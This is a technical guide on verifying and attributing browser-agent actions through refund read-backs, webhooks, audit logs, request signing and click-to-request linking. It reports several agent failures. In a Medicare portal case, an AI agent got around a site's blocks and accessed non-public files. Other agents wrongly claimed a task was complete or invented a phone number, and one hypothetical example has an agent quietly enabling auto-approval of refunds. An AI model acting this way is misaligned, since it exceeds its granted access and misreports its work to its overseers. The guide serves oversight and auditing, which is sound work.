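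Even a refund status of `succeeded` is not final, because the bank returns the money to Stripe if the customer has closed the account. That return can take up to 30 days. Customers normally see the credit about 5 to 10 business days after the refund begins. An operator who checks the status a minute after the click can record that Stripe lists the refund as `succeeded`, but should check again after 10 business days and after 30 days before recording it as paid.

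If the company refunds a payment soon after the charge, Stripe may reverse the charge instead of issuing a credit. The original charge then disappears from the customer's statement and no $240 credit appears, so a customer who looks only for a credit could conclude that the refund failed. Stripe labels these cases as a `reversal` in the refund object.

A customer who paid by bank debit can also be repaid twice, once by their bank in a dispute and once by the company as a refund. For a $240 payment, reading back the refund object would show one $240 refund, although the customer had received $480.

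### Webhooks

A webhook is an HTTP request that a service sends when something happens in an account. It goes to an address the account's owner has chosen. For refunds, Stripe sends `refund.created`, `refund.updated` and `refund.failed`. A recorder should listen for all three, since a failure may come weeks after the agent's session.

Only someone with administrative rights in the account can register an address, and the address must point to a public HTTPS server. If the company has its own Stripe account, it may be able to register one even though another firm wrote the billing portal. A person who uses an agent to shop online can't receive the shop's webhooks.

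Several things can go wrong between the event and the recorder:

If the recorder's server is down, Stripe keeps trying to deliver the webhook for up to three days, waiting longer between attempts. So if no webhook has arrived an hour after the click, that is weak evidence that nothing happened.

The recorder may receive the same event more than once, because a service that gets no acknowledgment sends the event again. The recorder should save each event's identifier and ignore repeats. Stripe sometimes creates two events with different identifiers for one change, so the recorder also has to compare the refund's identifier and the event type.

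A service's messages about events can arrive in the wrong order. *Event ordering*, from the money transfer company Wise, lists retries, network conditions and internal processing as causes. In an example from *Limitations*, in the documentation of the online shop service Fourthwall, a message that an order has changed arrives before the message that the order exists. Wise includes a timestamp in most events and, in some, a sequence number that rises with each event. Stripe advises against using its timestamps to determine order. They are in whole seconds, so two events can have the same one.

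**Missing events.** In rare cases, Stripe fails to generate an event and can't recover it later. Stripe's *Manage webhook endpoints* recommends querying the affected object directly when this happens. The operator can also request a list of events from the past 30 days that Stripe generated but could not deliver.

The safest approach is to query the refund again whenever a webhook arrives, because the query returns the refund's current state even if `refund.updated` arrives before `refund.created`.

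The recorder also has to check who sent the message, since anyone who finds the address can post a false one. Stripe computes a signature from the time, the exact body and a secret it shares with the account's owner. The recorder computes the same value and compares the two. By default, Stripe's libraries also reject a message whose timestamp is more than five minutes old, so an attacker can't resend an old one. The recorder should save the body exactly as it arrived, because even a change in spacing makes the check fail.

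This signature convinces the operator but may not convince anyone else. Both sides hold the same secret, so the operator could have forged the message. An auditor who doubts it should ask to see the refund in Stripe's own records.

### Confirmation emails

An email is often the only later confirmation that a consumer receives. It is easy to keep and doesn't depend on the agent's machine. The wording matters, because "We have refunded $240" confirms more than "We have received your request", which confirms only that the service accepted the request. The recorder should save the full message with its headers, which help show whether it came from the service.

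The refund email goes to the customer, so the operator may never see it. Stripe sends it only if the charge belongs to a customer in the company's account, that customer has a stored email address, and the company has turned on refund emails. A missing email therefore doesn't show that the refund failed. The refund object can include the transaction number printed on the email receipt, but a sample refund in Stripe's *List all refunds* has the status `succeeded` and no receipt number.

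### Reading the result back

A read-back works best as a comparison, so the harness should query the service both before and after the action. If the operator looks only after the click and finds a $240 refund, a colleague could have issued it that morning.

For the refund, the first query lists every existing refund for the original payment, with its identifier, amount and status. After the click, the harness repeats the query until a new refund appears or time runs out:

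```python
def read_back(list_refunds, ids_before, waits=(0, 2, 8, 30, 120, 600)):
    answered = False
    for seconds in waits:
        time.sleep(seconds)
        try:
            refunds = list_refunds("pi_5678")
        except OSError:                  # no answer this time
            continue
        answered = True
        new = [r for r in refunds if r["id"] not in ids_before]
        if new:
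            return "found", new
    return ("not found" if answered else "no answer"), []
```

`list_refunds` stands for whatever query the service offers. It has to return every refund for the payment, not just the first page of results. The waits total a little under 13 minutes, which is a reasonable limit for a site that normally updates within seconds. A service that processes refunds overnight needs another query the next morning. Because the function stops at the first new refund, the harness should query once more at the end of the run to catch any duplicates.

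The queries should not be able to change anything. Stripe offers restricted API keys, so the company can give the harness a key that can only read refunds.

The answer may also be out of date. The browser may load the response from its cache, and a page's script can display data loaded before the click. Large sites often serve queries from copies of the database that lag behind the original, and search results may lag further. The harness can reduce these problems by using a new browser context, requesting the refund by its number instead of searching for it, and waiting between attempts. An `Age` header in the response means it came from a cache. None of this rules out a lagging copy on the server, so one early "not found" is weak evidence that the refund doesn't exist.

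The operator then combines the original response with the read-back:

| Original response | Result of the read-back | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Any | One new refund of $240 | Stored, with its current status |
| Any | Two new refunds, or a different amount | Stored, and needs attention |
| Refused before any work began | Not found | Not stored |
| Success code | Not found | Unknown: accepted but not visible |
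| 202, 500 or no response | Not found | Unknown |
| Any | No answer | Unknown |

"Unknown" is a valid result, and the record should include the time of the last query and the date of the next one. While the result is unknown, the agent must not click "Approve" again. A person can look for the refund in the account's history, which the next section covers, or contact the service.

### Reading back without API access

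An operator with only an ordinary login can do the same read-back through the website. The harness opens the refund's page in a new browser context and records the traffic. The server's response is better evidence than the text on the screen because it may include the refund's number and status. A second login that can only view refunds is safer than the agent's own, and it prevents the model from altering the result as long as the harness, not the model, controls the session.

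If the traffic is unavailable too, as with many consumer agents, the interface is the only remaining source of evidence. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes a tool for desktop agents that has a sensible rule for this case. After each action that changes something, the tool observes the interface again and looks for evidence such as changed text, a closed dialog or a new item in a list. If the evidence is weak, the tool records this and does not treat the step as confirmed. Its logs can also distinguish an action that failed from one that worked but was not verified.

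One agent, Codex, completed 50.0% of a set of macOS tasks with the tool and 41.1% without it. Since the tool also changes how the agent finds and presses buttons, we can't credit the gain to verification alone. The evidence still comes from the screen, so the tool could accept a false "Approved" as confirmation. For a payment, the harness should at least close the page, open the refund again and check that the new status is still there.

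### Comparing the whole stored state

A read-back finds changes only in the records the operator thinks to query. If the agent approved the $240 refund and also ticked "Automatically approve refunds under $300", a query for refunds would show the refund but not the changed setting. Test environments can avoid this by comparing everything the site stores before and after a run.

*REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, introduces 11 imitations of popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and Airbnb, for testing agents. Each site keeps its data in the browser's `localStorage`, which survives page changes and reloads. Dates, prices and other data start the same in each run, so any difference at the end comes from what happened during the run. Opening `/finish` displays every difference between the initial state and the current one.

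To score a task that changes something, the test program compares the difference with a list of expected values. The run passes only if every value matches exactly. This catches agents that are wrong about what they did. Garg and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to buy two items but clicked the wrong button for the second, checked out with one item in the cart, and concluded that the task was complete.

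An agent that sends the right email but also deletes another one can still get a passing score unless one of the expected values covers the deleted message. The full difference at `/finish` does include the deletion, so a reviewer can find it without knowing to look for it. WebArena-Verified's network rules can also miss side effects that they don't cover. To check for side effects with the full difference, a tester should list the permitted changes and investigate all the others.

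The method works only if nothing else changes the site's data while the agent runs. In a live billing portal, colleagues issue refunds, customers pay invoices and scheduled jobs run at the same time, so their changes would be mixed in with the agent's. The company that owns the portal can avoid this by running the agent against a private copy of the database and comparing every table before and after the run. The copy also needs stand-ins for the payment company and the mail service, or the test could send real money and real messages.

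On someone else's site, the operator can approximate the method by saving selected pages or exports before and after each run. Settings, user permissions, email forwarding rules and scheduled payments deserve priority, because they change rarely and a mistake in them can have effects for months. Two snapshots taken an hour apart with no agent running show which values change by themselves.

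## Reading account activity records

Many services keep an activity record, a running history of what happened in an account. Examples are a sent mail folder, an order history, a bank statement and an administrator's audit log. The service writes these records whether or not the agent's operator recorded anything, so they can reveal gaps in the operator's files. If the billing portal's audit log lists a $240 refund and the browser recording has no matching request, either the recording is incomplete or someone else issued the refund.

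### Sent mail, orders and bank statements

Anyone with an ordinary login can usually read these histories. A sent mail folder holds each message in full, so it shows what the agent told a customer. But anyone logged in to the mailbox, including the agent, can delete messages from it. The folder also omits mail that other systems send, such as the portal's refund email.

An order history lists purchases and usually their current status. It probably won't show smaller changes the agent made while ordering, such as a new delivery address saved to the account.

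A bank statement is the best evidence for the fourth claim about the refund, that the money reached the customer. It usually gives only a date, an amount and a short description, often without a time of day. It is also the slowest of these records, since a refund can take days to appear. The company's own statement may have no $240 line, because a payment company can subtract refunds from the next payout. A statement lists only money that moved, so it can't show a failed attempt or who approved the payment.

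### Audit logs at Google, Microsoft and GitHub

An administrator's audit log covers many more kinds of action. The table compares three such logs, using Google's *Data retention and lag times*, Microsoft's *Search the audit log* and GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*. GitHub is a service where developers store and share code. The delay listed for GitHub comes from *Why are my GitHub Audit logs showing a latency of 10-15 minutes* (2025), a help page from the security software company Panther.

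| | Google Workspace | Microsoft 365 | GitHub organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Separate logs for Gmail, Drive, Calendar, logins, administrator changes and other areas | User and administrator activity in email, files, Teams, accounts and other services | Changes to repositories, members, settings and billing; Git events, such as pushes of code |
| Main fields | Depend on the log | Time, user, IP address, activity, item | Time, actor, action, repository, country; IP address is optional |
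| Delay | A couple of minutes for Gmail, Drive and administrator changes; up to a couple of hours for Calendar | Typically 60 to 90 minutes for core services | Usually a few minutes |
| Retention | 6 months for most logs; 30 days for email log search | 180 days, or one year for core services with an E5 licence; up to 10 years with an add-on | 180 days; 7 days for Git events |
| Who may read it | Administrators | People with an audit role | Organization owners |
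| Reads as well as changes | Some | Some | Some |

Google warns that some entries arrive later than its stated delays and that, in rare cases, it never reports an event. Microsoft does not commit to any delivery time. As with webhooks, an empty result soon after an action is therefore only weak evidence that no event occurred.

A search can also miss an entry that is already in the log. In Microsoft's tool, a search by operation name returns nothing if the name is slightly wrong. The tool's keyword search doesn't cover the detailed data in each entry, so a search for a refund number may not find the entry that contains it. GitHub shows only the past three months unless the user specifies an earlier date.

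GitHub's exports leave out Git events that started in the web browser, including those a browser agent triggers. If an agent clicks a button to merge a pull request (a proposed change to the code), the exported Git events don't include the push that put the change into the main version.

Microsoft keeps its core services' records for a year if the user who performed the action has an E5 licence, one of its more expensive plans, and for 180 days otherwise. An operator who gives the agent a cheaper account may therefore lose the agent's records six months before those of human users with E5 licences. Upgrading after an incident doesn't help, because a new licence or policy doesn't change how long Microsoft keeps records it has already stored.

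Some organizations need to keep logs for much longer. The Australian government's security manual recommends keeping certain types of log data for at least seven years, according to the Australian Signals Directorate. To keep a log that long, the operator can export it regularly or have the service send a continuous copy. GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise* describes continuous copying, which is available to enterprise owners. If the owner pauses the stream, GitHub holds a week of events. After a pause of three weeks or more, it discards those events and restarts the stream from the present.

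The three services also differ in how far an administrator can interfere with the log. Administrators can't delete entries from Google's log or change how long Google keeps them. On Microsoft's service, they can turn off audit logging or set a policy that keeps certain new records for only seven days. An agent working in an administrator's account could do the same, so the agent's account should not have those rights.

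### Whether the log includes reads

Opening a file does not change it, but an agent that reads a confidential contract may later paste part of it into an email. To trace the leak, an investigator needs to know who opened the contract and when.

Services log reads unevenly. GitHub has a category of events for access to a resource. According to Practical 365's *Purview Audit Standard Searches Still Malfunctioning*, Microsoft announced an event called MailItemsAccessed in January 2019, then ran into bugs while introducing it. TheNote's *Updates to Gmail log events*, a copy of a Google notice, describes a "message content accessed" event that applies only when Google's Gemini reads the mail. Contentful, which sells software for managing website content, says in *Introducing near real-time audit logs* that it can deliver records of both reads and writes to a customer's storage within about five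 minutes.

Unless a service states that it logs every read, the absence of an entry doesn't show that the agent left a file unopened.

### When the agent appears as the user

All these records identify an account but not who is operating it, which is their main weakness. Suppose an employee lets an agent use her logged-in browser. The portal receives her cookie with the refund request and writes her name in the audit log. The agent's requests come from her computer, so they carry her IP address, and the `User-Agent` header names Chrome whether she or the agent is acting. Nobody can tell from this log alone which of them clicked "Approve".

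Some services label their own agents in their activity logs. GitHub lists Copilot, its coding assistant, as a separate actor, and an administrator can filter the log by that name. Google's *Run a search in the audit and investigation tool* lists a log of user and agent activity in Workspace Studio, a Google product for automating tasks. But another company's browser agent gets no such label when it uses a person's session.

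The most reliable way to distinguish an agent's actions from a person's in an activity log is to give the agent a separate account. The log then has a name such as "refund-agent" in the user field, and the company can restrict what that account may do. The log no longer shows who acted if a person logs in to the agent's account to fix a problem, or if several agents share it. Some sites charge for each account or allow only one per customer, and a person who wants an agent to shop with a saved card and delivery address may have no practical way to use a second account.

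If the agent has to share an account, the operator can send its traffic through a dedicated IP address and filter the log for that address. This works only if nobody else uses the address and it doesn't change. Microsoft's log includes the IP address of each action, but GitHub's includes it only as an option. Addresses rented from a cloud company are harder to interpret later. Meunier and Major, engineers at Cloudflare and Google, note in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) that the cloud company owns such an address while someone else runs the agent, and little connects the two.

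The operator can also log the agent in separately, so that the service gives it its own session. The login time marks the earliest moment the agent could have acted in that session. A separate session is useful if the service shows a session identifier next to each action, but many don't. GitHub can find every event performed with a particular access token, which helps with agents that use its API. But its log doesn't show how the user authenticated for actions in the web interface, so a token search can't find those actions.

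### Requests that the agent signs

A newer approach adds proof of the agent's identity to each request. HTTP Message Signatures is a standard for signing parts of an HTTP message with a cryptographic key. Web Bot Auth, the protocol that Meunier and Major describe, applies it to automated traffic:

1. The agent's provider creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at an HTTPS address.
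2. For each request, the agent's software signs selected parts with the private key and adds three headers containing the signature, a list of what it covers, and the address of the public key.
3. The service fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the service can log the address as the agent's identifier.

Shortened, a signed version of the refund request might look like this:

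```
POST /refunds/approve HTTP/1.1
Host: billing.example.com
Content-Digest: sha-256=:(hash of the body):
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.example.net"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
  "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig");
  created=1791208987;expires=1791209287;
  keyid="(key identifier)";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:(signature):
```

`@authority` is the host name, and the two long numbers make the signature valid for five minutes. The example covers more than the protocol's minimum, which is the host name or full address plus the `Signature-Agent` entry. A signature that covers only the host name and that entry is valid for any request to the host until it expires, so someone who copied it from an ordinary page view could attach it to a refund approval. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours, which still leaves plenty of time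 for misuse.

The minimum does not cover the body, which contains the $240 amount. To protect the amount, the agent has to send a hash of the body in `Content-Digest` and sign that header too. If someone then changed the amount to $2,400, the check would fail.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the parts of the request it covers. It does not show who operated the agent or whether the user authorized the refund. If a vendor signs for all its customers with one key, the signature and the cookie together show that the vendor's agent acted in this employee's account, but they do not identify the run. Most HTTP requests are unsigned, so a missing signature is not evidence that a person clicked.

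In a dispute, these signatures are stronger evidence than a webhook's because only the agent's side holds the private key, so the service can't forge a request from the agent. To verify the signatures later, the service has to store the signed headers and a copy of the public key, since providers remove old keys from their published lists.

#### Adoption in 2026

The protocol is still a draft. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes internet standards, issued Meunier and Major's current version on 1 September 2026. That version expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group replaces it.

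Companies have nevertheless begun to use Web Bot Auth. *web-bot-auth*, a blog post about the protocol, reports that OpenAI signs requests from its Operator browser agent and that Google is experimenting with signatures for Google-Agent. It adds that Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel can check these signatures. According to the web-scraping company Crawlbase (2026), Cloudflare added the protocol to its verified bots program on 1 July 2025. AgentLair's *Web Bot Auth · Agent identity* reports that Google Cloud Fraud Defense, a bot detection service announced in May 2026, also supports it. These accounts are secondhand, and two come from companies with products in this area, so an operator should confirm the details with the vendor.

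Most of this activity is about whether to let a bot in. A firewall can verify the signature and admit the agent without passing the result to the application that writes the audit log. Neither Microsoft nor GitHub lists a signature among the main fields of its log. For now, a separate account for the agent is more useful than a signature to an operator who wants to find the agent's actions afterwards.

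### Comparing the log before and after a run

The operator can use an activity record to look for effects that nobody expected:

1. Before the run, list every account the agent can reach and save the current state of each record. Include settings and sent mail as well as the audit log.
2. Ask people who share those accounts to stay out during the run, or to note what they do and when.
3. Note the start and end of the run in UTC.
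4. After the run, export every entry for the accounts, without filtering by type of action.
5. Export again after the service's usual delay and once more the next day.
6. Remove duplicates, then sort the remaining entries into those that fit the agent's recorded actions, those that fit a person's notes, and those that fit neither.

The operator should select audit log entries by the time of the event, not by whether they are new in the export. A change a colleague made before the run may reach the log only after the first export, and would otherwise look like the agent's work. For records without exact times, such as bank statements and lists of settings, the operator needs to compare the current version with the copy saved in step 1. The saved copy also shows whether anything has disappeared, for example from the sent mail folder.

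GitHub's stream can deliver the same event twice, so the operator should compare identifiers, as with webhooks. If the records have no identifiers, two entries with the same time, user, action and object are probably duplicates. But they could also be two real refunds, for example, so the operator should check the refund numbers before deleting either entry.

Suppose the billing agent works from 14:00 to 14:20 UTC in an account that it shares with an employee, and the portal's log can lag by 90 minutes. The operator exports the log at 14:25 and again at 16:00:

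| Event time | Entry | First export that includes it | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:58:41 | Customer's address changed | 16:00 | Before the run |
| 14:03:07 | Refund of $240 approved | 14:25 | Fits the agent's recorded actions |
| 14:05:12 | Automatic approval turned on for refunds under $300 | 16:00 | None |
| 14:10:30 | Refund of $85 approved | 16:00 | In the employee's notes |

An operator who stopped at 14:25 would have seen only the expected refund. The setting change at 14:05 is an unexplained effect, a recorded change that no recorded GUI action accounts for. The employee may have forgotten to note it, the recorder may have missed a click, or a scheduled job may have made the change. The operator should turn the setting off first, since it can keep paying refunds during the investigation.

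The employee's notes are the weakest part of this method, because people forget what they did and may not want to admit a mistake. If the account matters enough, it is better to run the agent when nobody else is working than to rely on notes. Scheduled jobs will still run, but they tend to repeat at the same times each day, so the operator can recognize them from earlier logs.

If the browser sent a commit request but the activity log has no matching entry, the operator should mark the effect as "not yet in the log" and search again before the retention period ends.

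### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the agent was researching public medical spending and found a way around the site's blocks. The Australian government said the site, which publishes statistics, held no individual medical records.

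The best timeline comes from emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarizes them, with times in Australian Eastern Standard Time (AEST), ten hours ahead of UTC:

| Event | Date | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accesses the files | 19 June, around 4 to 5 a.m. | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
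| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | 83 |
| The agency's security team sees the email | 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | 84 |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the access to 18 June and the discovery to 11 August, and counts 84 days from access to notification. The access date differs because 4 a.m. on 19 June in AEST was still 18 June in UTC and in the United States. The 84-day count probably combines an American date for the access with an Australian date for the email, since the gap is 83 days in either time zone alone.

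OpenAI found the incident through a retrospective review of its own records, covering billions of evaluation and training runs. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that the company began the review partly because of a separate July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. News reports don't identify which records revealed the access, which could have been the agent's commands, its network traffic or the model's own messages. The government's systems did not detect the access, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

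An account activity record might not have helped, because the agent didn't use an account. According to OpenAI's email, the model made the server carry out instructions sent without a password through the public reporting interface. The web server's log of incoming requests would be more promising evidence, as would a history of changes to its files, since the agent also created a small test file. If the agency had deleted such logs after 30 days, they would have been gone almost two months before the email arrived.

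The agency also needs its own evidence to check OpenAI's account. According to the email, the model had read material including parts of internal program files and settings. Asianet Newsable reports that the company described narrower access, limited to aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI's statement that it found no evidence of access to patient records is also based on its own review. The agency's penetration testers helped confirm that the vulnerability existed, but that shows only what an intruder could have done. Investigators would need records from the server to establish which files the agent opened in June.

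## Linking a request to the click that caused it

After recording the session and sorting the traffic, the operator has two timestamped lists, one of the agent's GUI actions and one of commit requests. The operator still has to assign each commit request to one action, or to "none".

One action can cause several commit requests, such as a refund and an email, but each request is linked to at most one action, the one that triggered it. The keystrokes that filled in an amount contributed to the request without triggering it, so the record can list them separately. The record must also allow a request to have no linked action, because a timer in the page or a person using the same browser may have sent it. A method that always picks the nearest click would attribute these requests to the agent.

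The list of actions should come from the browser as well as the model's messages. In ClawBench's Soko Glam run, Zhang and colleagues found that the message log ended when the agent looked at the checkout page. Only the browser's event log showed the agent typing an address afterward. On the Doodle task, advertisements in the page kept reloading and inflated the action count, so the event log needs cleaning. GPT-5.4 also ran about a dozen scripts in the Doodle page after it had trouble with the time grid. A script can send a request without a click, so the list should include script calls.

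### Time windows

The simplest method links a request to an action if the request starts within a fixed time after the action. If the agent clicks "Approve" at 14:03:07.398 and the refund request starts at 14:03:07.412, the gap is 14 milliseconds. Both times must come from the same clock or be converted as described earlier. The operator also needs the time of the click itself, because Playwright's click command first waits for the button to become visible and enabled and so can begin seconds before the click.

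The weakness of this method is that unrelated requests also fall inside the window. Suppose they arrive at an average rate of *r* per second and the window lasts *w* seconds. Divide the window into *n* short slices. Each slice contains an unrelated request with a probability of about *rw*/*n*, so the chance that every slice is empty is (1 − *rw*/*n*)ⁿ. As *n* grows, this approaches exp(−*rw*). The chance of at least one unrelated request in the window is therefore:

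*P* = 1 − exp(−*rw*)

In ClawBench, the median Claude Sonnet 4.6 run made 710 requests and the median duration was 593 seconds, which gives a realistic rate of about 1.2 requests a second. At that rate, the probability *P* that at least one request arrives by chance within a two-second window is 1 − exp(−2.4), or 91%. If the operator considers all traffic, a request that follows a click within two seconds is therefore poor evidence that the click caused it.

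The result changes if the window applies only to requests that might commit something:

| Requests considered | Rate per second | Chance of one in a two-second window |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1.2 | 91% |
| POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE | 0.245 | 39% |
| Those with commit-like wording | 0.0006 | 0.1% |

The last two rows spread ClawBench's average counts per run over the same 593 seconds. These estimates are rough because the counts cover eight models and the duration covers only one.

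The formula assumes that unrelated requests arrive at a constant rate, independently of each other and of the clicks. Real traffic comes in bursts, since one page load can trigger dozens of requests. Bursts leave more of the session empty, so a window at a random moment would contain a request less often than the formula predicts. But windows that follow clicks aren't random, because clicks often start bursts. The rate of 1.2 also includes requests that the agent's own actions caused, so it overstates the unrelated traffic. The formula doesn't apply to a page that polls its server every five seconds, where the chance of a poll in a two-second window is 2/5.

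The 0.1% in the table is the chance for a single window, but the median Sonnet run made 61 browser tool calls. Two-second windows after each call add up to 122 seconds, or 21% of the run. If a script in the page sent one commit request at a random moment, it would have about a one in five chance of landing in a window and being wrongly attributed to the agent. Clicks and typing made up about 40% of the model's tool calls in successful runs, so using only the windows after those calls reduces the chance to about 8%.

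A fixed window can also be too short. In *User Intention-Based Traffic Dependence Analysis for Anomaly Detection* (2012), Zhang, Banick and colleagues tested a method for detecting malware that sends data without the user's knowledge. They compared it with a simpler method that used only timing and the identity of the program. For one participant who often used Google Maps and Google Search, the simpler method recognized only 24.7% of the legitimate requests that theirs did, because scripts on those pages kept requesting data after the preset threshold of 15 seconds from the click.

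The window's length should therefore depend on the action. *Causality-based Sensemaking of Network Traffic for Android Application Security* (Zhang, Yao and Ramakrishnan, 2016) sets it, for Android apps, to the average delay between related requests plus ten standard deviations. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1% of delays can be ten or more standard deviations from the average, whatever their distribution. An operator could measure the delay after "Approve" in a test account. If it averaged 15 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 4, the window would be 55 milliseconds. At 1.2 requests a second, the chance of an unrelated request in that window is about 6%. The 1% limit holds only if the live site behaves like the test account, and a handful of test clicks gives a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

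### One action at a time

The harness can make timing more informative by separating actions. It waits until the network is quiet, performs one action, and waits for quiet again before the next. Any commit request that starts between the two quiet periods can be attributed to that action unless something else sent it.

Requiring complete network silence causes long waits on an ordinary site. If requests arrive at random at rate *r*, the average time until *q* seconds pass without one is (exp(*rq*) − 1)/*r*. For a two-second silence at 1.2 requests a second, that is 8.4 seconds. Over 61 tool calls, the waits would add about 510 seconds to a 593-second run. If the harness ignores everything except POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE, the average wait falls to 2.6 seconds and the total to about 157 seconds. Ignoring known trackers as well would reduce the total further, at the risk of missing a change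 that a site makes by GET.

The actual delay may be much smaller, because the harness can send the model a screenshot immediately and monitor the network while the model chooses its next step. The median Sonnet run had nearly ten seconds between tool calls, probably much of it spent waiting for the model. Waiting adds the most delay when the model requests several actions in one turn or writes a script that performs them, because the harness then has to pause between inputs that would otherwise follow immediately.

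The harness needs its own timer for this wait, restarted by each new relevant request, because Playwright's `networkidle` state describes the loading of a page. Once a page has reached that state, waiting for it again after a click returns immediately. The timer should depend on when requests start, not on whether connections are open, since a WebSocket may stay open all day. The wait also needs an upper limit, perhaps ten seconds, and the harness should mark any action whose wait reached it.

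The method can link a delayed request to the wrong click. A webmail page that offers "Undo" might hold a message for 20 seconds before sending it. If the harness waits two seconds after clicking "Send" and then clicks "Archive", the send request will start after the "Archive" click. Waiting longer after such actions solves the problem, but only if the operator knows about the delay.

### Call stacks and frames

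If the operator has confirmed in a test account that the "Approve" button calls `approveRefund`, finding that function in the refund request's call stack suggests that the button triggered the request. Two clicks on "Approve" produce identical stacks because the stack shows only which code ran, so the operator still needs timing to tell which click caused the request.

A stack contains only the functions running at that moment, which is why delayed work breaks the chain. Suppose the portal puts approvals in a queue:

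```javascript
approveButton.addEventListener("click", () => {
  queue.push({customer: "Example Ltd", amount: 240});
});

setInterval(() => {
  while (queue.length) sendApproval(queue.shift());
}, 3000);
```

The click handler adds the refund to the queue and finishes. Up to three seconds later, the browser runs the timer's function, which sends the request. The stack then contains `sendApproval` and the timer's function but nothing from the click.

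Promises cause a similar gap. A promise is an object that stands for a result not yet ready, such as a server's answer. If the click handler waits for a fraud check before it sends the refund, the browser runs the rest of the handler later, on a new stack. Chrome can keep the earlier stack and attach it to the new one if the recorder calls `Debugger.setAsyncCallStackDepth` with a depth above zero. This often makes it possible to trace the request back to the click through promises and single timers, though it slows the page somewhat.

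Recording the earlier stack doesn't link a queued request to its click if a repeating timer sends the request. The timer's earlier stack shows where the page started the timer, usually while loading, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the page approved a refund without a click. A timer in the stack is therefore weak evidence against a click. Messages between a page and a worker also break the link between a request and its click.

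Some requests have no useful stack. A message over an open WebSocket has none, for example, and an ordinary HTML form that the agent submits without a script may have none either. Many sites also shorten function names to single letters before release. The operator can still identify a function by its file and position, but both may change with every new version of the site.

The `frameId` adds another check by identifying the frame that made the request. If the agent clicked in the main page and the request came from an advertising frame, the click probably didn't cause it. But a mismatch doesn't prove this, because a card form in one frame can send a message to the page around it, which then makes the payment request from its own frame.

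### Identifiers on requests

The harness can also number its actions and put the current number into each request. CDP's `setExtraHTTPHeaders` adds headers to every request from a page. Playwright can limit them to one site:

```python
current = {"action": "none"}

def add_number(route):
    headers = {**route.request.headers,
               "x-agent-action": current["action"]}
    route.continue_(headers=headers)

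context.route("https://billing.example.com/**", add_number)

current["action"] = "37"
page.get_by_role("button", name="Approve").click()
```

The refund request carries the number 37, but so does every other request to the portal until the harness changes the number, including polls unrelated to the click. A request that leaves the queue after action 38 begins will carry 38, even if action 37 caused it. Like a time window, the header therefore shows only which action was current when the request was sent. Unlike a time window, it doesn't require anyone to align two clocks, because the number stays with the request and appears in the proxy log.

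Trace Context, a W3C standard, provides a common format for such identifiers. Companies use it to follow one operation through several of their own computers. Its main header looks like this:

```
traceparent: 00-7c1e5a90b3d24f6688aa10c29d4e73f5-0000000000000025-01
```

The parts, all in hexadecimal, are the format version, a 32-digit identifier for the whole operation, a 16-digit identifier for the step that made the request, and flags. The harness could use the longer identifier for the run and the shorter one for the action, as in this example, where 25 is hexadecimal for 37.

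An identifier shows that a click caused a request only if the page's own code passes it from the click to the request. The click handler would store the identifier with the refund in the queue, and `sendApproval` would add it to the request three seconds later. A company that owns the portal can add this code. OpenTelemetry, an open-source toolkit for tracing software, includes browser code that does part of this. On someone else's site, the operator would have to change the page's scripts, which could break them.

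Sites may also reject or ignore the header. If a request goes to a different site, the browser may first send a preflight request to check whether that site accepts the extra header. Chrome DevTools lists `HeaderDisallowedByPreflightResponse` among the reasons for a blocked request, so the recorder could cause a payment to fail. Bot detection could treat an unfamiliar header as a sign of automation. A portal that uses Trace Context may replace the harness's identifier with its own, and many servers discard headers they don't recognize. Messages on an open WebSocket have no headers to hold an identifier.

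If the operator needs the number only for their own records, the safest option is not to send it. The harness can instead signal the proxy when each action begins, and the proxy can write the number next to the request in its log.

### Matching values

When an agent types something unusual into a form, the text appears in the request body. If the agent enters a refund of $83.17 with the note "Replacement for damaged kettle", and a commit request contains both, the request almost certainly came from that form. Matching the typed values works even when a queue has broken the call stack and delayed the request by a minute.

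A match is stronger when the value is rarer. The note will probably appear in one form's requests, while a quantity of "1" could appear in hundreds. A simple test is to count the requests in the session that contain the value. The recorder should also look for the value in other formats. An amount of $240 may appear as `240`, `240.00` or, in cents, `24000`, and dates vary even more. If the page encrypts or hashes a field, the match fails.

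If a request contains the values the agent typed, the match shows which form they came from but not which click sent them. Pages often send the same values before the agent clicks anything, to save a draft or request a price preview. In the $240 refund example, the agent types nothing because the amount is already on the page, so the harness has no typed values to match. It can match values from the DOM snapshot instead, but the page may send those values in many other requests.

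Comparing values can also reveal what the agent made up. In one ClawBench run for the charity Make-A-Wish, the agent supplied a phone number that wasn't in the user's data, but the judge still passed the run. If such a number appears in both the typed text and the request body, an operator can tell that it came from the agent rather than a site setting.

### Learning which event triggers another

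The Virginia Tech researchers combined several of these signals, first with fixed rules and then with machine learning. In the 2012 study, Zhang and colleagues linked a page's first request to a click if the request came from the same program as the click and matched the clicked address. They counted a later request as the child of an earlier one if it came from the same program within 15 seconds and its `Referer` header contained the earlier request's site.

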